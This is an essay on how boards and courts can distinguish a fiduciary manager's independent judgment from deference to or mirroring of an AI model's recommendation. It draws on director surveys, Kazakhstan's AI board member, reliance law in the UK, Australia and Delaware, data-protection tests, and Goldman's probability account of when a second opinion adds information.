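# How a board can tell a manager's independent judgment from repetition of an AI model's output

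## Managers, boards and the models they share

A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to use entrusted power for another person's benefit. Company directors, trustees and pension fund managers are all fiduciaries. Shareholders and pensioners pay fiduciaries in good part for their judgment, but mostly cannot check their decisions. Many fiduciaries now consult an AI model before they decide. Often it is a shared model, meaning one that several people consult although others count on their opinions being separate. A fiduciary whose decision matches the model's recommendation may have thought the matter through and agreed, or may have passed the answer along, and the two look alike from outside. The boards that oversee fiduciaries have good reason to want to know which happened, but no obvious way to find out.

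### How a recommendation reaches a board

A board of directors (in a pension fund, usually a board of trustees) governs an organisation without running it day to day. It appoints the chief executive, sets limits on what managers may do alone and takes the biggest decisions itself. "Manager" here means anyone whose decisions the board oversees, such as a chief executive, finance chief or investment officer.

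A pension fund might consider buying a stake in a toll road. The investment officer's staff collect the figures and write an analysis, and she forms a view. If the purchase falls within her limits, she decides, and the board of trustees reviews her record later. If it is larger, she writes a recommendation, which the trustees receive with their other papers some days before they meet. They read it, question her and vote. Few of them could redo her work. *AI in the Boardroom* (Chandler, 2026) quotes Megan Pantelides of Board Intelligence, a London firm that sells software and advice to boards, who explains that most board members work part-time across several boards and that a risk can be buried in a 200-page pack of papers.

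Directors therefore see a proposal largely as management presents it. Goodwin's *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026), a law firm's guidance for directors, describes AI as a partial remedy, because a director who can use it to question the record directly depends less on management's presentation. That seems right, but a model can be used at every step of the toll-road decision: the staff's analysis, the officer's view, her written recommendation and the trustee's summary of it. If the same model helped shape the recommendation and then summarized it, the trustee has gained less independence than she thinks.

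### What directors and executives do with AI

Published figures on directors' use of AI look hard to reconcile. Barker's *Why directors remain dubious about AI* reports a March 2025 survey by the UK's Institute of Directors, in which 62.5% of directors said they personally used AI in their work and 49.4% said their main organisation used it in its operations. About half of the directors who used AI did so only "sometimes", according to Bell (2026), in *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture by an Australian chief justice. Bell also cites a 2025 survey by the accounting firm PwC of 638 directors in the United States, 35% of whom said their boards had brought AI into their oversight work. OnBoard (2026), which sells software for board meetings, put the share of directors using AI for board work at 92% in a survey that closed on 1 June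 2026, up from 69% in its 2025 survey.

Some of the gap between 35% and 92% comes from the time between the two surveys, and some may arise because people who answer a software vendor's survey tend to favour software. The questions also differ. PwC asked what the board does as a body, while OnBoard asked what individuals do, so a director who pastes the board papers into a chatbot at home counts towards OnBoard's figure but quite possibly not towards PwC's.

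That private use makes decisions harder to trace. *How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026), a survey report from the accounting firm Deloitte, found that nearly half of public companies had not formally enabled or standardised AI for board activities, and that most respondents did not know whether their directors used such tools. In OnBoard's survey, 63% of boards had no formal policy on AI use, and only 6% had an enforced one with signatures and reviews. Outsiders know even less. In April 2026, Bell's researchers reviewed the public reporting of the 21 largest listed Australian companies and found no standard practice for reporting on AI or its governance.

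Board Intelligence surveyed 405 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs about their boards' discussions of AI. They worked in the UK, the US, the Nordic countries and the Middle East, at organisations with revenues above £50 million. Pantelides (2026), in *Board decision-making under pressure as AI forces leaders into higher-stakes choices*, reports that 84% of the directors said their boards had discussed which decisions should remain human-led. Chandler breaks the answers down further: 49% were actively discussing which parts of decision-making to delegate to AI, 34% had discussed AI without formally proposing a change, and 15% had left any action to management. Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, describes the same 49% as boards reviewing which decisions people should go on making. One description emphasises what to hand to AI and the other what to keep with people, and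 Chandler points out that Board Intelligence has a commercial interest in boards' shortcomings. The safe reading is that most boards of this kind have at least raised the subject. Senior executives want boards to go beyond discussion, with 99% of those surveyed for PwC and The Conference Board's *Board effectiveness* (2026) saying that the board should be using AI for oversight.

Bell lists uses of AI that include preparing meetings, comparing a company with its peers, making investment decisions, setting prices, choosing personnel and testing strategy. Birchall's interviewees describe more unusual uses. Executives rehearse difficult meetings with digital replicas of their colleagues, and a director at one company that makes many acquisitions has AI argue against every deal. Some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is normally the chair's job. These uses differ in how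 much of the thinking they leave to people. A director still has to weigh an argument against a deal, whereas using AI to break a tie comes close to letting it make the decision.

### A tool at Lloyds and a vote in Kazakhstan

In April 2026, Lloyds Banking Group became the first FTSE 100 company to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. The agent comes from Board Intelligence, which has trained it to help with cybersecurity, financial analysis, mergers and other subjects. Lloyds told Retail Banker International that it was "trialling AI tools" to prepare better for discussions. Preparation is still the main use, though directors and executives also use the agent to check for bias in their decisions. Pippa Begg, who runs Board Intelligence, imagines a later version that could almost interrupt a meeting to disagree, but she calls giving it a formal vote a "dangerous leap".

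Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's state holding company, has given an AI system a vote on its board. The company controls many of the country's largest oil, gas, uranium, rail and power companies. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced the system, SKAI, as a "digital independent member" of the board. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model inside a closed computer system, and it analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. It took part in its first meeting in October 2025, and Samruk-Kazyna's chief executive told the press that it "voted on all the items".

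Birchall reports that Kazakhstan's financial regulator says SKAI's appointment breaches national law. According to Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, the country's law on joint-stock companies allows only a natural person, meaning a human being, to be a director. The fund told an association of minority shareholders that a separate statute lets its sole shareholder, the government, elect the board. Ospanov replies that a rule about who elects directors does not settle who is eligible. Somebody also has to upload SKAI's papers, configure its part in the meeting and perhaps sign its ballots, and a court might read that as delegation, which the joint-stock companies law forbids to directors.

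SKAI remains on the board as a pilot under new management. *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (Smolina, 2026) reports that a new chief executive took over on 1 December 2026, after the authorities detained his predecessor in a corruption investigation, and that the president wants proposals within a month for reforming the whole fund.

Other organisations have given AI a role on a board or committee without a director's vote. International Holding Company, in Abu Dhabi, announced a non-voting AI observer for its board in early 2024, according to the International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members*. Pantelides told Chandler that Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, has an AI member on its investment committee.

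The board can at least see when SKAI votes. If a director brings a chatbot's answer to the meeting and votes accordingly, the model also influences the decision, but the minutes record the vote as hers.

### Why it matters who did the thinking

One reason is that a fiduciary has a legal duty to use her own judgment on behalf of the people she serves, and Goodwin's lawyers warn that untested AI output is no substitute for it. A manager who approves whatever a model recommends may fail in this duty even if the model is excellent and her pensioners end up richer.

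A board also wants information from its manager. Suppose the trustees already have the model's recommendation to buy the toll road, and the investment officer tells them she agrees. If she weighed the purchase herself, they have learned something from her agreement. If she would have agreed with any recommendation, they are paying her salary for an opinion they already had. A family investing its own fortune, with no trustees to satisfy, would have the same complaint.

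If the officer, the fund's outside adviser and a dozen other pension funds rely on one model, a single flaw in it can affect all of them at once and leave nobody in a position to notice. Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors for the search firm Odgers, raised a similar worry with Birchall, that a tool few directors fully understand could become a new source of groupthink.

No single remedy serves all these concerns. An officer who studies every proposal carefully, using the same data and methods as the model, may fully meet her legal duty and still give the trustees little that the model had not given them. An officer who rejected a tenth of the recommendations at random would occasionally avoid an error that other funds were making, but she would not be exercising judgment. A board therefore has to know which concern it is acting on before it can say what would count as a satisfactory answer.

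This section distinguishes independent judgment, deference and mirroring. A manager exercises independent judgment when she reaches or adopts a decision through her own assessment, and that assessment could have differed from the model's advice. She defers when she follows the model because she has concluded, on her own grounds, that it deserves to be followed on the matter. She mirrors the model when she follows its recommendation without any assessment that could have led to a different decision.

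None of these is the same as being an "independent director". In company law, that label generally concerns a director's ties to the company, such as working for it or doing business with it. SKAI joined its board as an independent director. Someone can judge independently or mirror a model's output whether or not they have such ties.

### Two hundred proposals

Suppose a pension fund's investment officer decides on 200 proposals, 100 good and 100 bad. Assume, generously, that the trustees eventually learn which were which, including those she rejected. Before each decision, she sees an AI model's recommendation to approve or reject the proposal. The model is right on 160 proposals and wrong on 40, and it is equally accurate on good and bad ones, so it recommends approving 80 of the good proposals and 20 of the bad.

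Her decision matches the model's recommendation in 180 cases and differs from it in the other 20, which are called overrides. Each case has only two possible answers, so an override is right exactly when the recommendation is wrong.

| | She follows the model | She overrides it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 150 (both right) | 10 (only she is wrong) | 160 |
| Model wrong | 30 (both wrong) | 10 (only she is right) | 40 |
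| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

She is right 150 + 10 = 160 times, exactly as often as the model. Her ten rescues and her ten blunders cancel out.

A trustee who suspects the manager of copying can point to the 180 agreements, the 30 errors she shares with the model, and the fact that the fund would have had just as many right decisions without her. Another trustee might answer that any two competent judges of the same proposals will agree most of the time, and that she caught ten of the model's mistakes. Neither trustee knows how she made any of her decisions. Perhaps she worked through every proposal before looking at the recommendation. Perhaps she checked the model's past performance, concluded that it was usually better than she was, and followed it unless something looked odd. Or perhaps she signed whatever it recommended, except on the twenty occasions when a colleague objected and she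 gave way, in which case the colleague caught the ten mistakes. Any of these histories could produce the same table, so the table alone can't show whether she judged the proposals herself or copied the model.

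## What the law asks of a director's own judgment

The UK's Companies Act 2006 gives directors separate duties to avoid conflicts of interest (section 175) and to exercise independent judgment (section 173). Consulting an AI model seldom creates a conflict of interest, but it raises the question of whether the judgment was the director's own.

Company law deals with a director's own judgment largely through rules on reliance, which set out whose advice she may follow and how much checking she must do first. The people who drafted the statutes had human advisers in mind.

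### The English duty

Section 173 is meant to keep directors out of positions where they cannot, or do not, exercise any discretion, according to the legal commentary *Deploying AI To Assist Board Decision-Making* (Mondaq, 2026). It does not require a director to work everything out herself. She may give weight to the views of someone who knows more than she does, provided she has "weighed that fact critically".

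The section does not list approved advisers, so it does not rule out an AI model. The commentary treats a model's output as analogous to professional advice. When courts decide whether a director reasonably relied on an adviser, they consider whether she had reason to doubt the advice, whether the adviser was fit for the job, whether she asked all reasonable questions, and whether she could reasonably have formed her own view. By that standard, a general chatbot would be a weak basis for valuing a toll road, and a valuation model that the fund had tested on its past purchases would be a better one.

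The nearest precedents involve people who deferred to someone else. Bishopsgate Investment Management was a trustee of pension schemes for Robert Maxwell's companies. His son Ian, a director of Bishopsgate, signed transfers that gave away pension assets because his brother Kevin had already signed them, and in the early 1990s the Court of Appeal held him liable. In *Turner v Turner* (1984), the trustees of a family trust had for years signed whatever documents the man who set it up sent them, without realising that they had any choice. The judge set their decisions aside. Both cases would probably have been decided the same way if Ian and the trustees had deferred to an AI model instead.

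The consequences can be milder under English law. If directors never considered the company's interests, a court applying *Charterbridge Corporation v Lloyds Bank* (1970) asks whether an honest and intelligent director could reasonably have believed that the transaction benefited the company. A manager who copied a good recommendation may therefore have breached her duty but owe no compensation.

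A board can also limit its own discretion in advance. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, gave an algorithm called Vital a seat on its board as an observer without a vote. The firm's managing director later said that the board had agreed to make no positive investment decision without Vital's corroboration. Bell finds it difficult to reconcile what looks like a veto with a board's collective decision-making. Section 173 permits directors to act under an agreement, properly made by the company, that restricts their future discretion, but a board's private resolution to follow a model's output isn't obviously such an agreement.

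### Whom an Australian director may rely on

Australia's Corporations Act has no direct equivalent of section 173, although directors must still give adequate consideration to their decisions and keep their discretion. Section 198D allows directors to delegate powers to a committee, a fellow director, an employee or "any other person". Section 190 makes them responsible for the delegate's actions unless they believed on reasonable grounds that the delegate would act in line with directors' duties and was reliable and competent. They must also have held the belief about competence in good faith and made any inquiry the circumstances called for. An AI system is not a person under the Act, so Bell concludes that directors have no power to delegate to one and get no protection if they try.

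Under section 189, a court will presume that a director reasonably relied on information or advice if it came from a suitable employee, professional adviser, expert, fellow director or committee, and if she relied on it in good faith after making "an independent assessment" of it. The other side may rebut the presumption. Bell reads "expert" as a person who gave or prepared the advice, which excludes a chatbot. A director who pastes the board papers into a chatbot and follows its answer therefore doesn't get the presumption, though she hasn't necessarily broken the law.

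Usually, though, a model's output reaches the board through a person. If the investment officer of an Australian company recommends the toll road after putting the figures through an AI model, her directors are relying on an employee, and section 189 covers reliance on employees. Bell asks whether the directors must then also believe that she is competent with AI. He also asks whether a lawful delegation becomes unlawful if the delegate merely hands the task to a model. He leaves both questions open because, as a sitting judge, he might have to decide them. He suggests that boards require management to disclose when it used AI for a report or recommendation, how it checked the output and whether it considers the result reliable.

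The words "independent assessment" are also hard to apply to an AI system's advice. A director who doubts an engineer's traffic forecast can ask to see the assumptions and can consult another engineer. Bell wonders how a director could assess advice from a system whose data and reasoning nobody can inspect. The obstacle is real but perhaps smaller than he suggests, because the director can still check the system's forecast against traffic on comparable roads, much as she might check the forecast of an engineer whose mathematics she couldn't follow.

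### Delaware and the sale of Trans Union

Many of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Section 141(e) of the state's General Corporation Law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on information from anyone else, if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the person was chosen with reasonable care by or for the company.

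It is hard to count an AI model as "any other person". A software company is a legal person, so directors might argue that they relied on the vendor, but that argument would be stronger if the vendor had analysed the deal than if it had sold them a chatbot subscription. Directors have a stronger case if their finance chief uses a model and presents the results as her own report.

Delaware's business judgment rule presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Courts normally leave a decision alone unless the challenger can rebut that presumption. *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) is the best-known case in which directors lost it because they hadn't informed themselves. Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran Trans Union, arranged to sell the company for $55 a share when the market price was about $38. His board approved the sale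 after a two-hour meeting, relying largely on his 20-minute talk. The directors had no valuation study and had not read the merger agreement, and Van Gorkom did not know its essential terms.

The Delaware Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that the directors had been grossly negligent. They had claimed protection under section 141(e), but the court said that a report must deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". It reached this result without deciding that $55 was too low. A director who approved an AI model's recommendation without examining it could face the same criticism even if the model was right.

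A careless director would be unlikely to have to pay damages. In 1986 Delaware allowed companies to exempt their directors from such damages, and most large companies did. The exemption does not cover bad faith, so a director who knowingly neglected her duties might still be liable.

### What the court decided in *ASIC v Bekier*

The first Australian judgment to discuss directors' use of AI came from a case about the casino company Star Entertainment Group. In December 2022 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator, sued eleven of Star's current and former directors and officers. The claims concerned their handling of money-laundering risks and misleading statements to Star's bank. Two executives admitted breaches before trial. On 5 March 2026, according to ASIC's *26-040MR Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*,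 Justice Michael Lee found that two more, former chief executive Matthias Bekier and former chief legal and risk officer Paula Martin, had breached their duty of care. He dismissed the claims against all seven former non-executive directors, who had no management jobs at the company.

ASIC proved four of its seven allegations against Bekier and all three against Martin, according to *ASIC and The Star* (Hanrahan, 2026). The court later fined Bekier $700,000 and Martin $400,000 and banned them from managing companies for six and seven years respectively. Both filed appeals on 14 July 2026, according to ASIC's *26-123MR Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified*. ASIC is not appealing the dismissal of its claims against the non-executives.

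Lee rejected the non-executives' argument that nobody could expect them to read hundreds of pages before every meeting. He accepted that AI could help directors with their papers, but not that a summary could replace reading them. *Section 180 in action*, an analysis by the law firm Mallesons, quotes his remark that technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment". He also urged boards to adopt formal policies on AI instead of tolerating informal use.

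That sentence now appears in nearly every law firm's briefing on the subject, but it did not decide the case. The events came before ChatGPT's release, and ASIC did not accuse anyone of relying on an AI summary. Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026) rightly calls Lee's observations general comments and adds that Australia has no specific legal rules on the practice. Later judges may find Lee's comments persuasive but don't have to follow them.

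In deciding the case, Lee applied the settled rule that directors may rely on management without verifying what it tells them, unless they know, or with ordinary care should know, of something that casts doubt on it. On the case that ASIC ran, Star's executives had told the non-executive directors too little to arouse suspicion. A non-executive may therefore follow management's advice without redoing the work and still meet her duty of care. A board may reasonably expect more from an investment officer whose full-time job is to assess investments.

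### Two directors who asked ChatGPT

In July 2026 another Australian court dealt with directors who had actually used AI. The case was *In the matter of Lanmar Pty Ltd (No 2)*, which commentators also call *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*. Lanmar, a defence consulting firm, had three directors, who each controlled a third of its shares. Two of them, Martin Drebber and Peter O'Connor, grew unhappy with the work of the third, Drew Landes, according to Cole and Cooper's *When artificial intelligence and the law collide*. One texted the other that "he needs to go", and they then asked ChatGPT how to deal with him.

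ChatGPT produced a plan headed "HR problem resolution", which treated Landes as an underperforming employee although he was a fellow director and part-owner. The plan included the option of diverting business to companies that did not include him. Over the following months the two men hired staff without him, told the company's bankers not to speak to him and shut him out of a large naval tender. Justice Ashley Black found that they had oppressed a shareholder, partly because they excluded him without offering to buy his shares on reasonable terms. He appointed a receiver to sell all the shares in the company.

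Black observed that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser" on Australian company law. A separate claim that Drebber and O'Connor had breached their duties as directors failed, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, so the case did not establish that following a chatbot is a breach of duty. It is also only a partial example of mirroring, because they wanted Landes out before they consulted the model, and the judge accepted that they may well have believed he was underperforming. They took the method and the mistaken legal framing from ChatGPT, but a bad human consultant could have got them into the same trouble.

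### Why copying a bot may forfeit the business judgment defence

Australia's business judgment rule, in section 180(2), treats a director as having met her duty of care if she satisfies certain conditions. The decision must be in good faith and for a proper purpose, and she must have no material personal interest in it. Bell argues that a director who merely adopts a bot's recommendation will probably fail the remaining conditions. His argument runs roughly as follows:

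1. The rule protects only a business judgment, which means a conscious decision to act or not to act. In *ASIC v Rich* (2009), Justice Austin explained that a director who never turned his mind to a matter has made no such judgment.
2. The director must have informed herself about the subject as far as she reasonably believed appropriate, and must rationally believe that the decision is in the company's best interests.
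3. The belief must be her own, as the law professor Andrew Godwin has pointed out, and must rest on some arguable process of reasoning. It need not be convincing reasoning.
4. A director who simply adopts a bot's recommendation has not turned her mind to the judgment. She has no reasoning of her own to offer, and she may be unable to see the model's.

Bell concludes that it "must be extremely doubtful" whether she could use the defence.

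*Bekier* supports the first premise. The chief executive claimed the defence for some of his decisions about high-rolling gamblers. It failed because, on his own evidence, he had not considered the matter. The second and third premises come from the statute and earlier judgments. The fourth is easier to question because it depends on what "simply adopts" covers.

If the officer with the 200 proposals worked for an Australian company and signed whatever the model recommended, Bell's argument would apply to her in full. But if she deferred to the model because its record was better than hers, she made a conscious choice for an arguable reason, which seems to satisfy the first and third premises. The second is harder for her to satisfy, since knowing the model's success rate doesn't mean she knew about the toll road. However, the statute requires only that she inform herself as far as she reasonably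 believes appropriate, which might not be very far for a small, routine purchase. Bell writes of a director who "blindly" adopts a recommendation, so he may well have meant only mirroring, and his argument does not show that a director who defers loses the defence.

A director who loses the defence can still win the case, because ASIC, or whoever else sues, must prove that she took less care than a reasonable person would have taken in her position. Under current authority, though, she has to prove the elements of the defence herself, so she would need some evidence of her reasoning.

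### A possible duty to consult AI

Several scholars Bell discusses think the law may also push directors towards using AI. If directors must act on an informed basis, and a model can find or analyse information they would otherwise miss, a decision made without it may start to look uninformed. Patrick O'Malley suggests courts applying the business judgment rule will increasingly ask whether directors used all the AI tools that could have added value. Florian Möslein expects the duty to be informed to grow into a duty to obtain AI predictions. Godwin makes the milder claim that using AI for assistance could help show that a director's belief was rational.

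Bell thinks the strongest versions of this go too far. Boards often decide under time pressure, and he says they should ask whether they have enough reliable information, not whether they have consulted everything available. He accepts that directors may benefit from asking whether they should have used AI to check their view, especially when a decision depends on large volumes of data. No court has yet imposed such a duty in the cases above, but it seems likely to become easier to argue for as models improve.

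A duty to consult AI would not contradict Bell's argument about the business judgment defence, because a director could be obliged both to obtain the model's recommendation and to make up her own mind about it. But the duty, though meant to inform her judgment, could encourage her to copy the model for safety. If she bought the toll road against the model's recommendation and it lost money, the claimant would have a document showing that she had been advised not to buy, whereas if she followed the model and lost money, she could at least point to its recommendation.

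Natania Locke and Helen Bird, whom Bell also cites, argue that a director may also be failing to serve the company's best interests if she refuses to use a predictive model because she cannot independently judge how it works.

### The data-protection test

European data-protection law has had to settle when a person's involvement makes a decision more than automated. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. An automatic refusal of credit is the standard example. Buying a toll road is not that kind of decision, so the article would not apply to the investment officer. But a lender can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends, and a board faces a similar problem.

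Under guidelines that European regulators revised in 2018, a decision still counts as solely automated if an employee routinely applies the system's output "without any actual influence on the result". Whoever reviews the output must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German agency that supplies credit scores to banks. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The ruling concerned SCHUFA's obligations, but its reasoning is relevant to anyone who signs off on a model's output, because the output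 may in practice determine a decision that the person formally makes.

The UK has since replaced its own version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, had already said in its guidance on AI and data protection that reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation along with other factors. They should also have real influence over the outcome, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. A reviewer who approves recommendations as a matter of routine does not meet that standard.

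This test is more concrete than anything in the company statutes. A board can find out whether its officer has the power to reject a recommendation, the skill to question it, and enough time and information to do so. Her 20 overrides would help her case, since they suggest that the recommendation did not always determine the decision. But if a colleague prompted every one of them, he had most of the influence.

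Influence is also different from judgment. Random overrides would still affect the results, though they would fail the further requirement to weigh the data. A trustee who studies a proposal closely but is always outvoted has used her judgment without changing anything. The data-protection test protects the person affected by a decision, so it makes sense for it to concentrate on whether a human could have changed the outcome, whereas section 173 concerns whether the director did her own job.

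### What counts as proof, and what remains open

Courts reconstruct a director's thinking from documents and testimony, including minutes, messages and, increasingly, chat logs. In *Bekier*, the signed minutes carried particular weight. The non-executives gave no oral evidence. A&O Shearman's *ASIC v. Bekier* points out that the thin record helped them, because ASIC could not prove what they had known or discussed beyond it. The firm sensibly calls this a precarious basis for a defence. A director who needs the business judgment rule has to show that she made a judgment, and she can't do that with minutes that don't record one.

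*Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0* (Montagnani and Passador, 2026) raises a concern about the obvious remedy, which is to document more. The paper studies the EU's AI Act, which does not regulate boards directly but requires many organisations to document, trace and supervise their use of AI. It argues that courts defer to directors because they assume directors are the main decision-makers. If a model effectively decides and the directors complete the paperwork around it, the company can show an impeccable procedure even though the directors exercised very little judgment. The business judgment rule would then protect directors who had given up their role.

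Their argument is about where the law may be heading, and they do not count the boards that have gone this way. But Lee described something similar in *Bekier* that did not involve AI. According to AICD's *AI and board reporting*, he thought board packs had grown partly because they protect the people who prepare them from criticism. If managers will produce hundreds of pages to protect themselves, they will presumably also include a paragraph saying they critically reviewed the AI output, which a model could write for them.

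Courts have not yet decided whether a director may rely on a colleague's advice without knowing that it came from an AI model, or how much she must understand about a model before her assessment of its advice counts as independent. The existing cases give little guidance on deference. Ian Maxwell copied his brother, Trans Union's directors relied on an oral presentation, and Lanmar's directors borrowed a plan. None of them had tested an adviser's record, found it better than their own and followed the adviser for that reason.

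## When a second opinion adds information

Even if an investment officer who agrees with the model has fully met her legal duty, her trustees still have to decide how much more confident her agreement should make them in its answer. Philosophers have argued about a general version of this problem for 25 years. Their arguments are most relevant to a manager who has checked that a model is good but does not check its individual answers.

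### The guru and his followers

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree about a subject she cannot judge herself. He argues that she should not simply count the other experts on each side, because some may only be repeating what another believes. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them make his view no more credible than it was when he held it alone. Similarly, hearing a rumour from a fourth person should not increase a listener's confidence in it if she knows that all four accepted it uncritically from one source.

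The followers are right exactly as often as the guru is, so unreliability does not explain this. Goldman mentions Lehrer and Wagner's theory of pooled opinion, which gives some weight to anyone who does better than a random device. On that theory, each extra follower would move the layperson further towards the guru's view.

Goldman uses probability theory to show why they should not. Let H be some claim, such as "this proposal is good". Let X be the first source and Y the second, and write X(H) for "X believes H". To measure how strongly X's opinion supports H, divide the probability that X believes H if it is true by the probability that X believes it if it is false:

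P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not-H)

The vertical bar means "given". This fraction is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the existing odds on H by the ratio gives the new odds. If the ratio equals 1, X was just as likely to hold the opinion whether or not H was true, so the opinion carries no information about H.

The fund's model recommends investing in 80 of the 100 good proposals and 20 of the 100 bad ones, so its ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. Half the proposals are good, so the starting odds are even. A recommendation to invest raises them to 4 to 1, an 80% chance that the proposal is good. This works even if the model has no beliefs, because "X believes H" can stand for "the model recommends investing".

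If X and Y both believe H, the ratio for the pair is X's own ratio multiplied by a second fraction:

P(Y(H) | X(H) & H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) & not-H)

That fraction measures everything Y adds. The top is the chance that Y agrees with X when X is right about H, and the bottom is the chance that Y agrees when X is wrong. If Y follows X blindly, Y agrees with probability 1 in both cases, so the fraction is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence to X's opinion.

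### Copying some of the time

Goldman shows that a follower may add no information even if he sometimes disagrees with the person he follows. Y might follow X with a probability of only 0.80, or 0.40, but if he is just as likely to follow X into a false belief as into a true one, the two probabilities cancel as before. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector of X.

Of the 100 proposals in which the model recommends investing, 80 are good and 20 are bad. If the officer decided on each by private lottery, with an 80% chance of approval, she would approve about 64 good proposals and 16 bad ones. 80% of her approvals would be good, the same share as among the model's recommendations. With a 40% chance of approval, she would approve about 32 good proposals and 8 bad ones, and the share would still be 80%. She would then have rejected about 60 of the model's 100 recommendations,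 but the trustees would learn nothing new from her approvals.

For Y's agreement to count, Goldman requires that:

P(Y(H) | X(H) & H) > P(Y(H) | X(H) & not-H)

In words, Y must be more likely to believe H when X believes it truly than when X believes it falsely. Goldman calls this partial conditional independence. It is weaker than full conditional independence, which means that once we know whether H is true, we learn nothing more about Y's opinion from X's. Goldman does not require ordinary statistical independence, where knowing X's opinion gives no clue to Y's, because good judges never meet that standard. Barnett calculates in *Belief Dependence* that two people who are each right five times in six must agree at least two-thirds of the time, even if they have never met.

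### What the officer's agreement is worth

The officer does meet the condition. Assume that her overrides are split equally between good and bad proposals. Among the model's 100 recommendations to invest, she approves 75 of the 80 good proposals and 15 of the 20 bad ones. She follows the model 94% of the time when it is right and 75% when it is wrong, a ratio of 1.25. Her approval therefore raises the odds that a proposal is good from 4:1 to 5:1, and the probability from 80% to 83%.

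A fully independent judge who was right 80% of the time would approve 64 of the good proposals and only 4 of the bad ones. Her agreement would have a ratio of 4 and raise the chance that a proposal is good to 94%. The lottery officer with the 80% chance also approved 64 good proposals, and differed from her only in approving 16 bad ones.

Barnett adds a less familiar possibility. Two people with complementary skills may seldom or never make the same mistake, and their agreement is then worth more than that of two independent judges. All four officers in this table are right on 80 of the 100 proposals:

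| Officer | Good proposals approved (of 80) | Bad proposals approved (of 20) | Ratio | Chance the proposal is good if she agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every recommendation | 80 | 20 | 1 | 80% |
| The fund's officer | 75 | 15 | 1.25 | 83% |
| Judges independently | 64 | 4 | 4 | 94% |
| Never shares an error with the model | 60 | 0 | unlimited | 100% |

A board that compared these officers by accuracy alone would rate them equally. But if the board already has the model's recommendation, the first officer's agreement gives it no new information, while the last officer's agreement is enough to show that the recommendation is correct.

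The fund's officer gives the trustees more information when she rejects a recommendation to invest than when she agrees with it. Of the ten she rejects, five are good and five bad, so a rejection lowers the chance that a proposal is good from 80% to 50%. An independent judge's rejection would have the same effect, because she would reject 16 good proposals and 16 bad ones. The only difference is that the officer rejects fewer recommendations, 10 in 100 instead of 32.

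The ratio doesn't identify who did the thinking, since it would still be 1.25 if a colleague had prompted every override. An officer could also consider every proposal carefully and end up with a ratio of 1, because she rejected good recommendations as often as bad ones. Her overrides would then reflect independent judgment but give the trustees no information about which recommendations were good.

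People are poor at making this allowance unaided. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives the example of two friends who both predict a storm. The first friend's prediction raises your confidence from 50% to 68%. The second friend's raises it to 82% if they consulted different forecasts, but only to 76% if they read the same one. It still rises a little in that case because you can be surer what the forecast was. In experiments the paper reviews, people failed to appreciate how redundant a second report is when it draws on the same evidence as the first. Trustees who go by instinct will probably give the officer's agreement too much weight.

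### Two routes to partial independence

Goldman describes two ways Y could satisfy the condition. Y may form the belief independently of X, as when two people witness the same event separately or run separate experiments. Or Y may start from X's reasons, think of objections X never considered, and agree only after finding that the objections fail. In either case, if X had made a mistake, Y could have avoided it.

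For the toll road, the officer might use the first method by commissioning her own traffic count. Using the second, she might read the model's forecast, notice that it ignores a planned railway along the same corridor, and work out that the railway would take too few drivers to matter. She would then agree with every figure in the forecast, but her agreement would still be informative because she would have disagreed if she had found that the railway would take many drivers.

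Neither route guarantees that the officer's opinion adds information. A separate traffic count is useless if she does it badly, and critical examination helps only if it tends to catch errors. When someone has been persuaded by an argument, Barnett proposes asking how likely she was to accept it if it was good, and how likely if it was bad. The two answers are the same for an officer who finds any fluent reasoning convincing, however long she spends reading.

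When nobody knows how Y reached her opinion, the board has to decide whether to presume that it is independent. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may treat experts as independent until we learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed because people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third parties. He did allow a presumption of partial independence where there is reason to expect people to criticise one another, as scientists do. A board could grant its investment officer that presumption if she regularly argues with the model, but her title alone would be a weak reason to do so.

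### Coady and the good judge of forecasters

The philosopher David Coady attacked Goldman's argument in 2006. He rejected what he calls the non-independence principle, which holds that if you know one person's opinion depends entirely on another's, the dependent opinion should not change your view at all. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese survey of the dispute, trace his objection to the probabilities in Goldman's formula, which measure how confident it is reasonable to be on the evidence so far. Goldman holds these probabilities fixed, but Y's decision to trust X may be evidence about X, in which case they should change.

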